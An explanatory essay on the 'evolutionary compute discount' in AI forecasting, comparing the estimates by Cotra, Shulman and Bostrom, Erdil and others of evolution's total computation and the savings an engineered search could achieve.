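# How Much to Discount Evolution's Computation When Forecasting AI

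## What an evolutionary compute discount is

Some forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) start from an estimate of how much computation natural selection used to produce the human brain. Evolution is the only known process that has produced human intelligence, so forecasters use this estimate as a benchmark for how much computation it would take to develop comparable machine intelligence. Engineers can probably search more efficiently than natural selection did, and forecasters who think so divide the estimate by some large factor. The evolutionary compute discount is that factor, expressed in powers of ten.

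Two texts shaped this discussion, and neither subtracted a fixed positive number. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten and declined to estimate them more closely. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used a median discount of zero in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), with a long tail toward training that needs less compute, and allowed for up to five powers of ten of later improvement.

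### Why a forecaster would count it

The idea began as an argument that machine intelligence is possible. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he argued that animal brains show the same for intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that because evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, people can probably produce it too, before long. Shulman and Bostrom, who discuss both versions, add that Chalmers's argument leaves the method open, so engineers might imitate evolution or do something quite different.

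None of this yields a date. A forecaster needs a quantity for that, and Cotra thinks earlier forecasts counted too little computation. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that writers such as Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power and expected human-level AI once a machine that powerful became cheap. That estimate covers the computation needed to run the brain's program but leaves out the computation needed to find it.

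The total computation done by evolution is one estimate of how much it would take to develop human-level AI. The research group Epoch AI, in its summary of Cotra's report, describes evolution as a very large search through possible brains and environments that eventually found the human one. A forecaster could instead count only the computation a child's brain does while learning, but that would leave out the search for the learning procedure a newborn already has. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find that procedure, and engineers may have to redo that work.

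*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes two criticisms of the approach: biological quantities may not capture the computation that matters for intelligence, and a breakthrough in algorithms could make any such estimate obsolete. The second is easier to account for within the framework, because such a breakthrough amounts to a very large discount.

### Units and targets

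A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Total computation is measured in FLOP, and speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s or, in older texts, FLOPS. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10^15 FLOP/s. A brain working at that speed performs 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Her estimate for all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons is about 10^41 FLOP.

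An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so the lifetime and evolutionary figures differ by 17 OOM. Forecasters work with exponents because the gaps are this large, and an error of a factor of three hardly matters at this scale.

Cotra compares these totals with training computation. A neural network is a program with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of engineers feeding a network a million photographs labeled "dog" or "cat", with each photograph leading to a small change in the parameters. Training computation is the total FLOP this process takes, which is much more than the finished model uses each time it runs. AlphaStar, a 2019 system that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

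The forecasts also have different targets. Cotra's is transformative AI, meaning AI that makes economic growth about ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* puts the same threshold at roughly 20 to 30% annual growth in gross world product. To express this target as an amount of computation, Cotra asked how much it would take to train a single model that would have this effect if many copies were at work. Shulman and Bostrom used a stricter target, systems that match or exceed human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

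The discount depends on the target. Evolution's computation produced a complete human mind, whereas a transformative model, as Cotra told Filan, might be somewhat less capable overall than a person. Part of a forecast's discount can therefore come from choosing a less capable target, even if the search is no more efficient.

### Two ways to search

A genetic algorithm is natural selection in software. The program holds a population of candidate designs, scores each one, discards the poor scorers, copies the good ones with random changes, and repeats. The test that produces the scores is called the fitness function. Shulman and Bostrom observe that running it usually takes the most computation, because scoring a candidate for intelligence plausibly means simulating how its brain develops, learns and thinks. They therefore counted neurons, not just organisms, when they estimated the computation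 needed to repeat evolution on a computer.

Engineers train today's neural networks by gradient descent instead. The computer calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error on some examples, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In a network with a million parameters, testing one mutated copy gives a single score that shows whether its changes together helped, while a gradient calculation gives a million numbers, one for each parameter. The gradient calculation takes about as much computation as running the network a few times.

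This contrast is a large part of the case for a positive discount, and it is why Karnofsky expects machine learning to progress much faster than the trial and error of natural selection. But it isn't enough to determine the size of the discount. A million numbers computed from a few examples are noisy and partly redundant. Gradient descent also works best when the error changes smoothly with the parameters, and whether an animal lived to reproduce does not change smoothly.

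Besides searching more efficiently, an engineer can reduce the computation needed by leaving out traits that have nothing to do with intelligence. Much of natural selection acted on such traits, as in the contest between immune systems and parasites.

### The subtraction

The arithmetic is short:

log10(required computation) = log10(evolutionary total) − discount

The base-ten logarithm of a power of ten is its exponent, so a discount in OOM is subtracted from the exponent. With an evolutionary total of 10^41 FLOP and a discount of 6 OOM, the forecaster expects training to take 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of what evolution used. A discount of 8 OOM from the same total would give 10^33 FLOP, but so would a discount of 6 OOM from a total of 10^39 FLOP, so readers can learn very little from a discount quoted without its total.

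The same equation can be used to find the discount implied by an existing forecast. If a forecaster thinks that training will take 10^36 FLOP and accepts 10^41 as the evolutionary total, the implied discount is 5 OOM, even if the forecast wasn't based on evolution. The discount can also be negative, which would mean that engineers need more computation than the evolutionary total, perhaps because the estimate of that total left out something that mattered.

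Both terms on the right are uncertain. If the exponent of the total has a standard deviation of 3 OOM, and the discount is independent of it with a standard deviation of 4 OOM, then the answer has a standard deviation of 5 OOM, because the variances add (9 + 16 = 25). More careful work on the total alone would not reduce the uncertainty in the answer much.

A discount also depends on which year's algorithms it assumes. Cotra's median of zero is for 2020 algorithms, and she accounted for later improvement separately. A forecaster who includes later progress in the discount, and then applies an annual rate of improvement from 2020 onward to convert the compute estimate into a year, counts that progress twice.

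### Bound, central estimate and feasibility argument

The right discount depends on how the forecaster will use the total. An upper bound uses no discount, because the claim is only that evolution's computation would be enough, which can be true even if much less would do. Subtracting 6 OOM could make the bound false, since "at most 10^35 FLOP" is wrong if the real savings are only 4 OOM.

Karnofsky reasons this way when he calls the evolution analysis "very conservative", since a rerun of the whole history of natural selection should rediscover whatever is special about human brains. His *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends Cotra's method as a whole on similar grounds, arguing that it shows by what date the absence of transformative AI would be surprising, not which year is most likely for its arrival.

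Even so, the bound might not hold. Cotra thought there was about a 90% chance that evolution's amount of computation, or less, would be enough with 2020 algorithms. She thought a 25% chance of failure was defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. Her estimate covers only computation, and a project with enough of it could still lack the data or simulated environments needed for training.

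*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* disputes what the total should include. It argues that natural selection acts on whole organisms in their surroundings, so there is no reason to count only neurons. The post counts atoms instead and arrives at 10^70 operations, although its inputs multiply to about 10^60: 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment, one operation per atom per second, and 10^16 seconds. Either amount of computation is out of reach. The objection shows that 10^41 is not a strict ceiling, but it matters for forecasting only if engineers would have to simulate organisms and their surroundings atom by atom to evolve a mind. Shulman and Bostrom think it unlikely that the best environment for this purpose would copy nature so closely.

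Luck is a harder problem for the bound. Observers always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if it evolves on only one planet in an astronomically large number. If Earth was that lucky, a single rerun of its history would probably not produce intelligence, and the compute needed would include evolution on all the planets where intelligence never appeared. Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that survives this selection effect and found some in octopuses, crows and elephants, which developed complex learning and memory on separate branches of the evolutionary tree. This is evidence against many particular ways intelligence might be hard to evolve, but we can infer little from it about the last step from such animals to humans, which happened only once.

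A central estimate is a figure that the forecaster considers as likely to be too high as too low, so a discount of zero needs as much justification as any other. If forecasters believe that engineers can beat natural selection but subtract nothing, their estimate is too high by their own reasoning, unless something else, such as computation left out of the total, offsets the missing discount.

A discount changes a forecast less when the forecast also draws on other hypotheses. Cotra combined six hypotheses about the computation required and gave the evolution anchor, which uses evolution's total, a weight of 10%. Even a discount large enough to move that entire hypothesis from above her overall median to below it would shift only a tenth of the probability. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's report, similarly says that the forecast barely changes if one keeps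 only the hypothesis of a brain-sized model that learns tasks lasting hours to days. If a forecast uses the evolutionary total alone, each OOM of discount changes the estimate of the computation required by a full OOM.

A feasibility argument only requires the discount to be large enough. If evolution used 10^41 FLOP and a project can use 10^30, then repeating evolution's achievement becomes feasible at a discount of 11 OOM, and the conclusion is the same whether the true figure is 12 or 20. Even a wide range of estimates can therefore answer the question, provided that all of it lies on one side of the threshold. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) addresses this kind of question by estimating the computing power of the whole biosphere, including DNA, to see whether anyone could replicate evolution on a computer in practice.

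Shulman and Bostrom had the same purpose when they examined an argument which assumes that computers will soon be fast enough for genetic algorithms to match the cumulative effect of natural selection. They concluded that this might take savings of as many as 30 orders of magnitude, and a range of 5 to 25 could not show that such savings were available. They wrote that without an estimate to support the premise, one has to rely on the looser argument that a problem blind evolution solved is unlikely to be extremely hard for engineers.

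## Putting the evolutionary totals on one scale

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) and Cotra (2020) both estimated how much nervous systems have computed over evolutionary history, but they used different units. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, the speed a computer would have to sustain for a year to repeat the process. Cotra gives 10^41 FLOP, a total amount of computation. In the same units, and after correcting an error at the bottom of the earlier range, Cotra's figure falls just below that range, although comparing the exponents directly would place it inside. A discount of 10 OOM therefore leads to a different compute requirement depending on which total the forecaster starts from.

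### Counting insects

Shulman and Bostrom count only the evolution that followed the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. Much of the selection on Earth may have happened earlier, but it produced things like the molecules that supply cells with energy, which engineers don't need to reinvent because computers run on electricity. This choice leaves out an enormous number of organisms, since about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells are alive today, compared with 10^19 insects. But the computer scientist Eric Baum, whom they cite, argued that some developments relevant to AI are older than neurons, because the way genomes are organised is useful for evolutionary search.

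They then count neurons:

10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons each = 10^24 neurons

10^24 × 10, to allow for all other animals = 10^25 neurons

A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons and a honeybee just under 10^6, but most small insects may have only a few thousand, so using the fruit fly's count for every insect is a deliberately high estimate. The extra factor of ten covers copepods (tiny crustaceans), birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each, or less than 10^18 neurons altogether.

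The next input is the compute needed to simulate one neuron for one second, which depends on how much detail the simulation includes. Very simple models take about 1,000 FLOP. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical currents across a cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million. Multicompartment models divide each cell into sections and add another 3 to 4 OOM. Models that treat groups of neurons as units could take 2 to 3 OOM less than the very simple models, or 1 to 10 FLOP per neuron per second.

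To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must simulate it 10^9 times faster than it happened. The required speed is 10^25 × 10^9, or 10^34, times the computing speed needed per neuron. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total computation is the required speed times that number.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
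| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simple single neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartment | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

The highest figure in the speed column matches the paper's 10^44, but the lowest doesn't match its 10^31. With the stated inputs, the model that uses the least compute needs 10^34 FLOP/s. A result of 10^31 would require each neuron to use a thousandth of an operation per second, or one operation every 17 minutes. Perhaps the paper counts the saving from lower-compute models twice, but it doesn't show the multiplication.

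The correction strengthens their argument. They compared their range with the K computer, then the world's fastest supercomputer at 10^16 FLOP/s, and wrote that even another century of Moore's law would not close the gap. Computers were gaining one OOM about every 6.7 years. The printed low end of 10^31 is 15 OOM above 10^16, which would take 100 years at that rate, so the claim was barely true there. Reaching the corrected low end of 10^34 would take about 120 years.

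Converted to totals, the printed range is 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, and the corrected range is 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. Assuming a one-year run doesn't affect the total, because a ten-year run would need a tenth of the speed for ten times as long.

### Counting worms

Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation taking place each second. Almost all animals have neurons, so she dated the first neurons to when animals split from other complex life, about 6 × 10^8 years ago. She rounded this to 10^16 seconds.

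For the rate she used nematodes, a group of tiny worms. An estimated 10^20 to 10^22 of them are alive at any time. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, and Cotra allowed 10^4 FLOP/s per worm. She assumed that the average animal in our evolutionary history was about this simple:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

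This estimate of the computation behind human intelligence leaves out humans because there have been billions of them for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. By her figures, seven billion people perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, almost as much as the worms. But combining her 10^15 FLOP/s per brain with Shulman and Bostrom's limit of 10^7 people before agriculture gives less than 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what the worms perform.

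Cotra also writes that this rate held for about a billion years, which doesn't match her figure of 6 × 10^8 years. Without rounding, 6 × 10^8 years is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds and a billion years is 3.2 × 10^16 seconds, so the total would be about 2 × 10^41 or 3 × 10^41, respectively. The range of nematode populations matters more, since it can move the total by an order of magnitude either way.

### Why the two totals differ

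With the simple neuron model from the table, Shulman and Bostrom's total is 3 × 10^44 FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's. Three differences in the inputs explain the gap.

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so 10^21 worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 is about 33 times as many. Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s per worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, and the simple model's 1,000 is about 30 times as much. A billion years is about three times as long as 10^16 seconds. Multiplying 33 by 30 by 3 gives a combined factor of roughly 3,000.

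The compute per neuron is by far the least certain of these inputs, because the models in the table differ by 10 OOM. But a forecaster can't choose it freely, because it also determines the estimate for the human brain. For a brain with 10^11 neurons, that estimate ranges from 10^11 FLOP/s under the crudest models to 10^21 FLOP/s under the most detailed. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron. This per-neuron figure is much higher than the one she uses for a worm, since human neurons have many more synapses.

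If Cotra's view of brains is right, a typical animal neuron therefore performs between 33 and 10^4 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons would then perform between 10^43 and 3 × 10^45 FLOP in a billion years. Their total is 2 to 4.5 OOM higher than Cotra's, even with the same conversion from brains to FLOP. The lower end is more plausible, since they meant their neuron count to err on the high side and most of those neurons belong to insects.

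### Estimates from energy

Another approach starts from energy instead of counting animals. Computation uses energy, so the energy available on Earth limits how much computation can have happened here. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil uses this limit to derive an upper bound of about 10^45 FLOP.

He started from Landauer's principle, a result in physics which says that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, in proportion to the temperature. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out his steps. Earth receives and gives off about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules, so this energy could pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. He then reduced the figure for four reasons:

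- Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which makes each erasure a hundred times as expensive (2 OOM).
- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures (2 to 3 OOM).
- Real physical systems use far more energy than the theoretical minimum (4 to 5 OOM).
- Most of the energy plays no part in evolution (2 to 3 OOM).

Together these come to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years, which he thought "sufficiently big to be safe". The extremes of his ranges would give 10^43 to 10^46.

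Ahuja and Schmidt, who worked on the question part-time for two months in a mentorship programme, sought a tighter bound by replacing the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of a human. They reasoned that the average joule reaching Earth does less computing than a joule used by a person. This gave them an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's energy consumption, and 2 × 10^40 using all the food a person eats. Their best guesses were lower, at about 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37. If they are right, even Cotra's 10^41 is too high.

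But their method as described doesn't produce these numbers. Over a billion years, 4 × 10^24 joules a year comes to 4 × 10^33 joules. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Multiplying the two gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about 6.5 OOM above their bound. Erdil's allowance for energy that plays no part in evolution would bring this down to between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45, close to his own answer. Reaching their bound of 6 × 10^40 would take a further reduction of 3.5 to 4.5 OOM. Without a justification for that reduction, their figures are not a good reason to lower Cotra's total.

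The authors themselves warn that converting energy into FLOP might be "fundamentally flawed". They also note that published estimates of the brain's computing speed range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and any conversion based on the brain is at least as uncertain.

Erdil's bound is still useful for interpreting the table of neuron models. The Hodgkin-Huxley and multicompartment totals estimate how much computation it would take to simulate animals' neurons in detail. Both are well above 10^45, so they can't be estimates of how much useful computation the animals performed. Ahuja and Schmidt note that simulating a physical process can take much more energy than the process itself.

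### The cost of a world to evolve in

All the neuron counts leave out the animals' surroundings. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, thinks this makes the total too low. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal senses, so rerunning evolution requires simulating a world as well as brains. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo similarly needed a simulated board.

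Sempere didn't know how detailed the world would have to be, but gave two comparisons. The video game Minecraft needs hardware that can do about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. An Earth-sized planet with a complex atmosphere might need far more than today's supercomputers can provide. Ahuja and Schmidt converted such examples into totals by assuming that the hardware runs for the whole of evolutionary history. They got 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10^29 FLOP for an existing model of the global atmosphere. Both are more than 11 OOM below 10^41, so adding them would make a negligible difference.

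But those figures assume a single machine for 10^21 animals. A more informative test is how much computation the environment could use before it changed the total substantially. Cotra's animals together perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Using the same amount for the environment would provide 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for each of Earth's 5 × 10^14 square metres, or one Minecraft machine for every 25 square metres of land and sea. That would double the total, adding only 0.3 OOM. If every worm needed its own Minecraft machine, the total would rise to 5 × 10^48 FLOP, almost 8 OOM above Cotra's. The objection therefore matters only if small animals need detailed surroundings of their own.

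The forecaster Misha Yagudin made a similar point in conversation with Sempere. If the environment needs a tenth as much computation as the brains, the difference is within the estimate's margin of error, but if it needs ten times as much, the estimate is a mistake. Sempere thought the objection should change most people's forecasts only slightly.

Ahuja and Schmidt summarise a review of Cotra's report by Jennifer Lin, who would add the computation needed to simulate the bodies that connect brains to their surroundings, and to search through the many kinds of brain that evolution could try. She gave no figures for either. Given the state of virtual reality, she did not expect simulating the environment to be a technical obstacle, but she thought it could take a significant share of the computation.

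In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom considered the computation needed to simulate an environment and argued that engineers may not need a realistic one. AI programs often develop in abstract settings, such as theorem provers in symbolic mathematics or agents in simple games. Engineers might also use a well-designed test to evaluate a candidate with far fewer operations than its brain would perform in a lifetime. They could reward abstract reasoning directly, whereas natural selection also favored fast instincts and good eyesight.

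They also considered giving the simulated creatures robot bodies, so that the real world could serve as the environment and wouldn't have to be simulated. But the real world can't be sped up, so repeating important evolutionary developments this way might take millions of years.

The argument for abstract environments is plausible, but it concerns how much computation people would need to get a result similar to evolution's. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that this is a different quantity from the computation evolution used. We know that brains like ours can evolve in Earth's environment, but we would have to assume that they could also evolve in a symbolic or game-like one. Sempere wanted an upper bound that didn't depend on such assumptions.

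*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* avoids the assumption by counting atoms, and arrives at about 10^60 FLOP. This isn't a safe upper bound, because it allows only one operation per atom per second. Ahuja and Schmidt object that atoms affect one another, so the computation required grows faster than the number of atoms. Molecular simulations also usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds, and one operation per atom per step would bring the total to about 10^75 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt also question whether every atom in every person mattered for the evolution of intelligence. Leaving out those that didn't would lower the estimate.

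### How much luck could add

To allow for the possibility that evolution was lucky on Earth, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* suggests dividing the total by the chance of success. If one planet in a thousand produces intelligence, this adds three orders of magnitude.

The economist Robin Hanson's model of how often civilisations arise could supply the number. In his median scenario, a civilisation that expands through space appears once in every 10^20 planets. Taken at face value, this would add 20 orders of magnitude to the total, making the total useless for forecasting.

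A commenter on Erdil's post objected that running many attempts and keeping the best one is much less useful than running a single attempt for longer. Hanson's model shows why, because in it life has to complete several hard steps in order, each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. With n hard steps, the chance of completing them all in time T is roughly proportional to T^n. With Hanson's estimate of six steps, a run ten times as long is about a million times as likely to succeed.

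With n steps, the run must be 10^(20/n) times as long to make success 10^20 times as likely. For six steps that is about 10^3.3, so the correction is 3.3 OOM rather than 20. Ahuja and Schmidt give Hanson's plausible range as 3 to 12 steps, which would mean a correction between 6.7 and 1.7 OOM. They report that Erdil concluded the increase is at most about 6 OOM. This assumes that a simulated planet can stay habitable much longer than a real one, which seems reasonable.

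Correction may be unnecessary. In Hanson's model, on planets where intelligence appears in time, each hard step takes the same time on average, and that time is about as long as the planet's remaining habitable life. Earth should stay habitable for many hundreds of millions of years, but the change from apes to humans took only a few million, so it was probably not a hard step. If most of what matters for general intelligence evolved in that period, Earth's luck came earlier and engineers don't need to repeat it. Erdil was unsure about this argument. It also depends on Hanson's model, in which a hard step could still happen this quickly, though that is unlikely.

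Any luck before the first neurons is irrelevant to these totals. The origin of life, for example, may have been extraordinarily improbable, but engineers already have computers and don't have to wait for life to arise.

### Additions and discounts

A forecaster has to apply these corrections to the total before subtracting a discount. The correction for luck multiplies the computation required, so its logarithm is added to the exponent. The computation for an environment has to be added to the computation for the brains before taking the logarithm, which is why 4 × 10^29 FLOP makes no visible difference to 10^41.

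An upward correction of 6 OOM cancels a discount of 6 OOM, so comparisons between forecasters should use the net discount. The table below shows the discount needed to bring each estimate to 10^35 FLOP, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Estimate | Total (FLOP) | Discount needed to reach 10^35 |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, food energy | 2 × 10^40 | 5.3 OOM |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain energy | 6 × 10^40 | 5.8 OOM |
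| Cotra | 10^41 | 6 OOM |
| Shulman and Bostrom, cheapest model | 3 × 10^41 | 6.5 OOM |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | 3 × 10^44 | 9.5 OOM |
| Erdil's energy bound | 10^45 | 10 OOM |
| Cotra, plus 6 OOM for luck | 10^47 | 12 OOM |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed model | 3 × 10^51 | 16.5 OOM |
| Atom-by-atom simulation | 10^60 | 25 OOM |

Shulman and Bostrom mentioned savings of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude that apply to their own range, so subtracting those savings from Cotra's total would misrepresent what they wrote.

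The discount should depend on what the total includes. A total that counts every atom needs a large discount, because engineers almost certainly don't need to simulate every atom. A total that counts only neurons shouldn't be discounted for using a simpler environment, because it never included the computation needed to simulate the environment.

Cotra made a rough adjustment of this kind. She saw several ways to improve on evolution, such as using smaller populations, but she also suspected that her total was too low. It left out the evolution of whatever came before true neurons, and for early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She didn't estimate the possible savings or the undercount. She treated them as cancelling out and left her median at the evolutionary total, a choice she called "an easy fudge".

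### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to treat a rate as a total. Shulman and Bostrom make this mistake easier by saying that their FLOP/s range pertains to the number of computations performed in our evolutionary past. Forgetting to multiply by the number of seconds in a year makes the total 7.5 OOM too low, an error larger than the whole discount in some of the rows above.

The unit FLOPS-year, meaning one FLOP/s sustained for a year, avoids this problem. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used it in the discussion *Superintelligence reading group 3 AI and uploads*, where he gave Bostrom's estimate as 10^30 to 10^40 FLOPS-years. The top of that range is 4 OOM lower than in the 2012 paper, which gives 10^31 to 10^44. Christiano supposed that a project with $500 billion could buy about 10^20 FLOPS-years, and concluded that it would fall short by 10 to 20 OOM. With the paper's range, the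 shortfall is 11 to 24 OOM, or 14 to 24 after the low end is corrected.

It is also easy to make mistakes when multiplying many powers of ten. One example is the 10^70 in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, which Ahuja and Schmidt treated as a probable typo and replaced with 10^60. The post also gives the number of atoms as 10^40, but its own factors multiply to 10^44.

Other errors come from misquoting a total. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives Cotra's evolutionary total as 10^45 FLOP, but her report has 10^41. The error makes little difference to the retrospective's argument, which is mainly about the speed of algorithmic progress. But a reader who subtracted 6 OOM from the misquoted total would expect training to need 10^39 FLOP instead of 10^35.

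## Shulman and Bostrom: savings of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude

Shulman and Bostrom calculated their total to test one premise of an argument about genetic algorithms. Only one of the seven sections of their paper, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, is about computing power. Most of the rest is about whether intelligence evolved on Earth by luck. Later forecasters needed a number for the savings from better search, but the paper covers those savings in only a few paragraphs.

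### The premise that needs savings

The argument from evolutionary algorithms, as they call it, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms to recreate, on a human timescale, the cumulative optimization power of the natural selection that led to us.
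4. Therefore genetic algorithms will before long produce results comparable to some of evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

The first premise is well established. In the second, "non-hard" means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and that most planets with life also develop intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom contrast this with a case in which only one in 10^1000 planets with life does.

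Choosing between these cases depends on an unsettled question about what people can infer from their own existence. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand are created, someone who knows only that she exists should consider a thousand a hundred times as likely as ten. Likewise, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of the observers who do exist. Every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so on this view our existence alone doesn't show whether it evolves easily, and the evidence has to come from biology. Shulman and Bostrom found strong support for the premise under the Self-Indication Assumption and "perhaps moderate support" under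 the Self-Sampling Assumption. If the premise is false, any savings would also have to offset the correction for luck.

The discount enters with the premise about computers, because it requires the same optimization power as natural selection had, not the same amount of computation. The paper doesn't define a unit for optimization power, but the idea is how far a search gets towards its goal. A better search can get equally far with a millionth of the computation. The premise therefore holds if

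savings in OOM ≥ log10(speed needed to copy evolution) − log10(speed available).

The corrected range is 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s, and the K computer ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. The gap in 2012 was therefore 18 to 28 orders of magnitude, so the premise fails without large savings.

### The list of inefficiencies

They had good reasons to expect savings, because natural selection was not aiming at intelligence and searched for it in wasteful ways:

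- Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence.
- Intelligence has costs, including higher energy use and slower maturation, which can outweigh the benefits of smarter behaviour.
- Animals in very dangerous surroundings die young, which leaves less time for learning to pay off.
- Weak selection for intelligence slows the spread of each improvement, and so delays the improvements that build on it.
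- A species can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a much better design exists.
- Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring.
- Different mutations can have similar effects, but natural selection doesn't use the results of one to predict the results of another.

An engineer could avoid much of this. A program can score candidates on intelligence alone, set them tests of gradually increasing difficulty, and shift effort between refining good designs and trying new ones. Shulman and Bostrom think avoiding these inefficiencies would be "relatively easy" for someone using evolutionary algorithms, but they don't quantify any of them.

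### What the three numbers mean

Shulman and Bostrom write that "for aught we know" the savings could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. These numbers are examples, and nothing in the paper rules out 3 or 35. They are more definite that savings are possible. They find it plausible that an engineer could save "many orders of magnitude", and in their conclusion they call large efficiency gains "almost certainly possible". This is a reason to doubt a discount of zero, but forecasters can't use it to choose a specific discount.

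The paper also contains a fourth number that is easy to confuse with these. Shulman and Bostrom write that the argument depends on gains from clever search, "with perhaps as many as thirty orders of magnitude required". Thirty is the saving the argument might need, not one they expect engineers to achieve, so citing the paper for a discount of 30 OOM misreads it. They don't show how they got the number, but it is close to the 28 OOM gap between the fastest computer of the time and the top of their range.

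Subtracting each of the three example savings from the corrected range shows how little they settle.

| Savings | Speed needed for a one-year run (FLOP/s) | Shortfall on a 10^16 FLOP/s computer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^34 to 10^44 | 18 to 28 OOM |
| 5 OOM | 10^29 to 10^39 | 13 to 23 OOM |
| 10 OOM | 10^24 to 10^34 | 8 to 18 OOM |
| 25 OOM | 10^9 to 10^19 | None, or up to 3 OOM |

With savings of 5 or 10 OOM, evolving human-level intelligence was out of reach in 2012 under any of the neuron models. With savings of 25 OOM, feasibility depends on the model, and with the simplest one an ordinary desktop computer would have been fast enough to do this within a year. Nobody has done it, which is some evidence against combining the largest saving with the simplest neurons. The evidence is weak because the saving assumes a very well-designed search, and perhaps nobody has designed one.

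In the paper's conclusion, Shulman and Bostrom also call it "doubtful" that savings could reduce the requirement enough for the argument to succeed, so they must have thought that the savings were probably smaller than the gap. This is the closest they come to an estimate, and they don't explain how they reached it. It also fits awkwardly with their statement that even a rough estimate is difficult.

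### Whether the list supports a number

A forecaster can estimate each inefficiency separately and add up the exponents only if the inefficiencies waste computation independently of one another, and several don't. Selection for other traits, the drawbacks of intelligence and early death all weakened selection for intelligence, and that weak selection slowed the spread of improvements. A program that scores only intelligence removes all four inefficiencies at once.

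Suppose that natural selection favoured intelligence a hundredth as strongly as an engineer's test would. The engineer would then need roughly a hundredth as many generations, a saving of 2 OOM. A forecaster who credited each of the four inefficiencies with 2 OOM would get 8 OOM, overstating the saving by a factor of a million. The two inefficiencies concerning mutations also overlap, because an engineer who can predict the effects of mutations can also predict which will be lethal.

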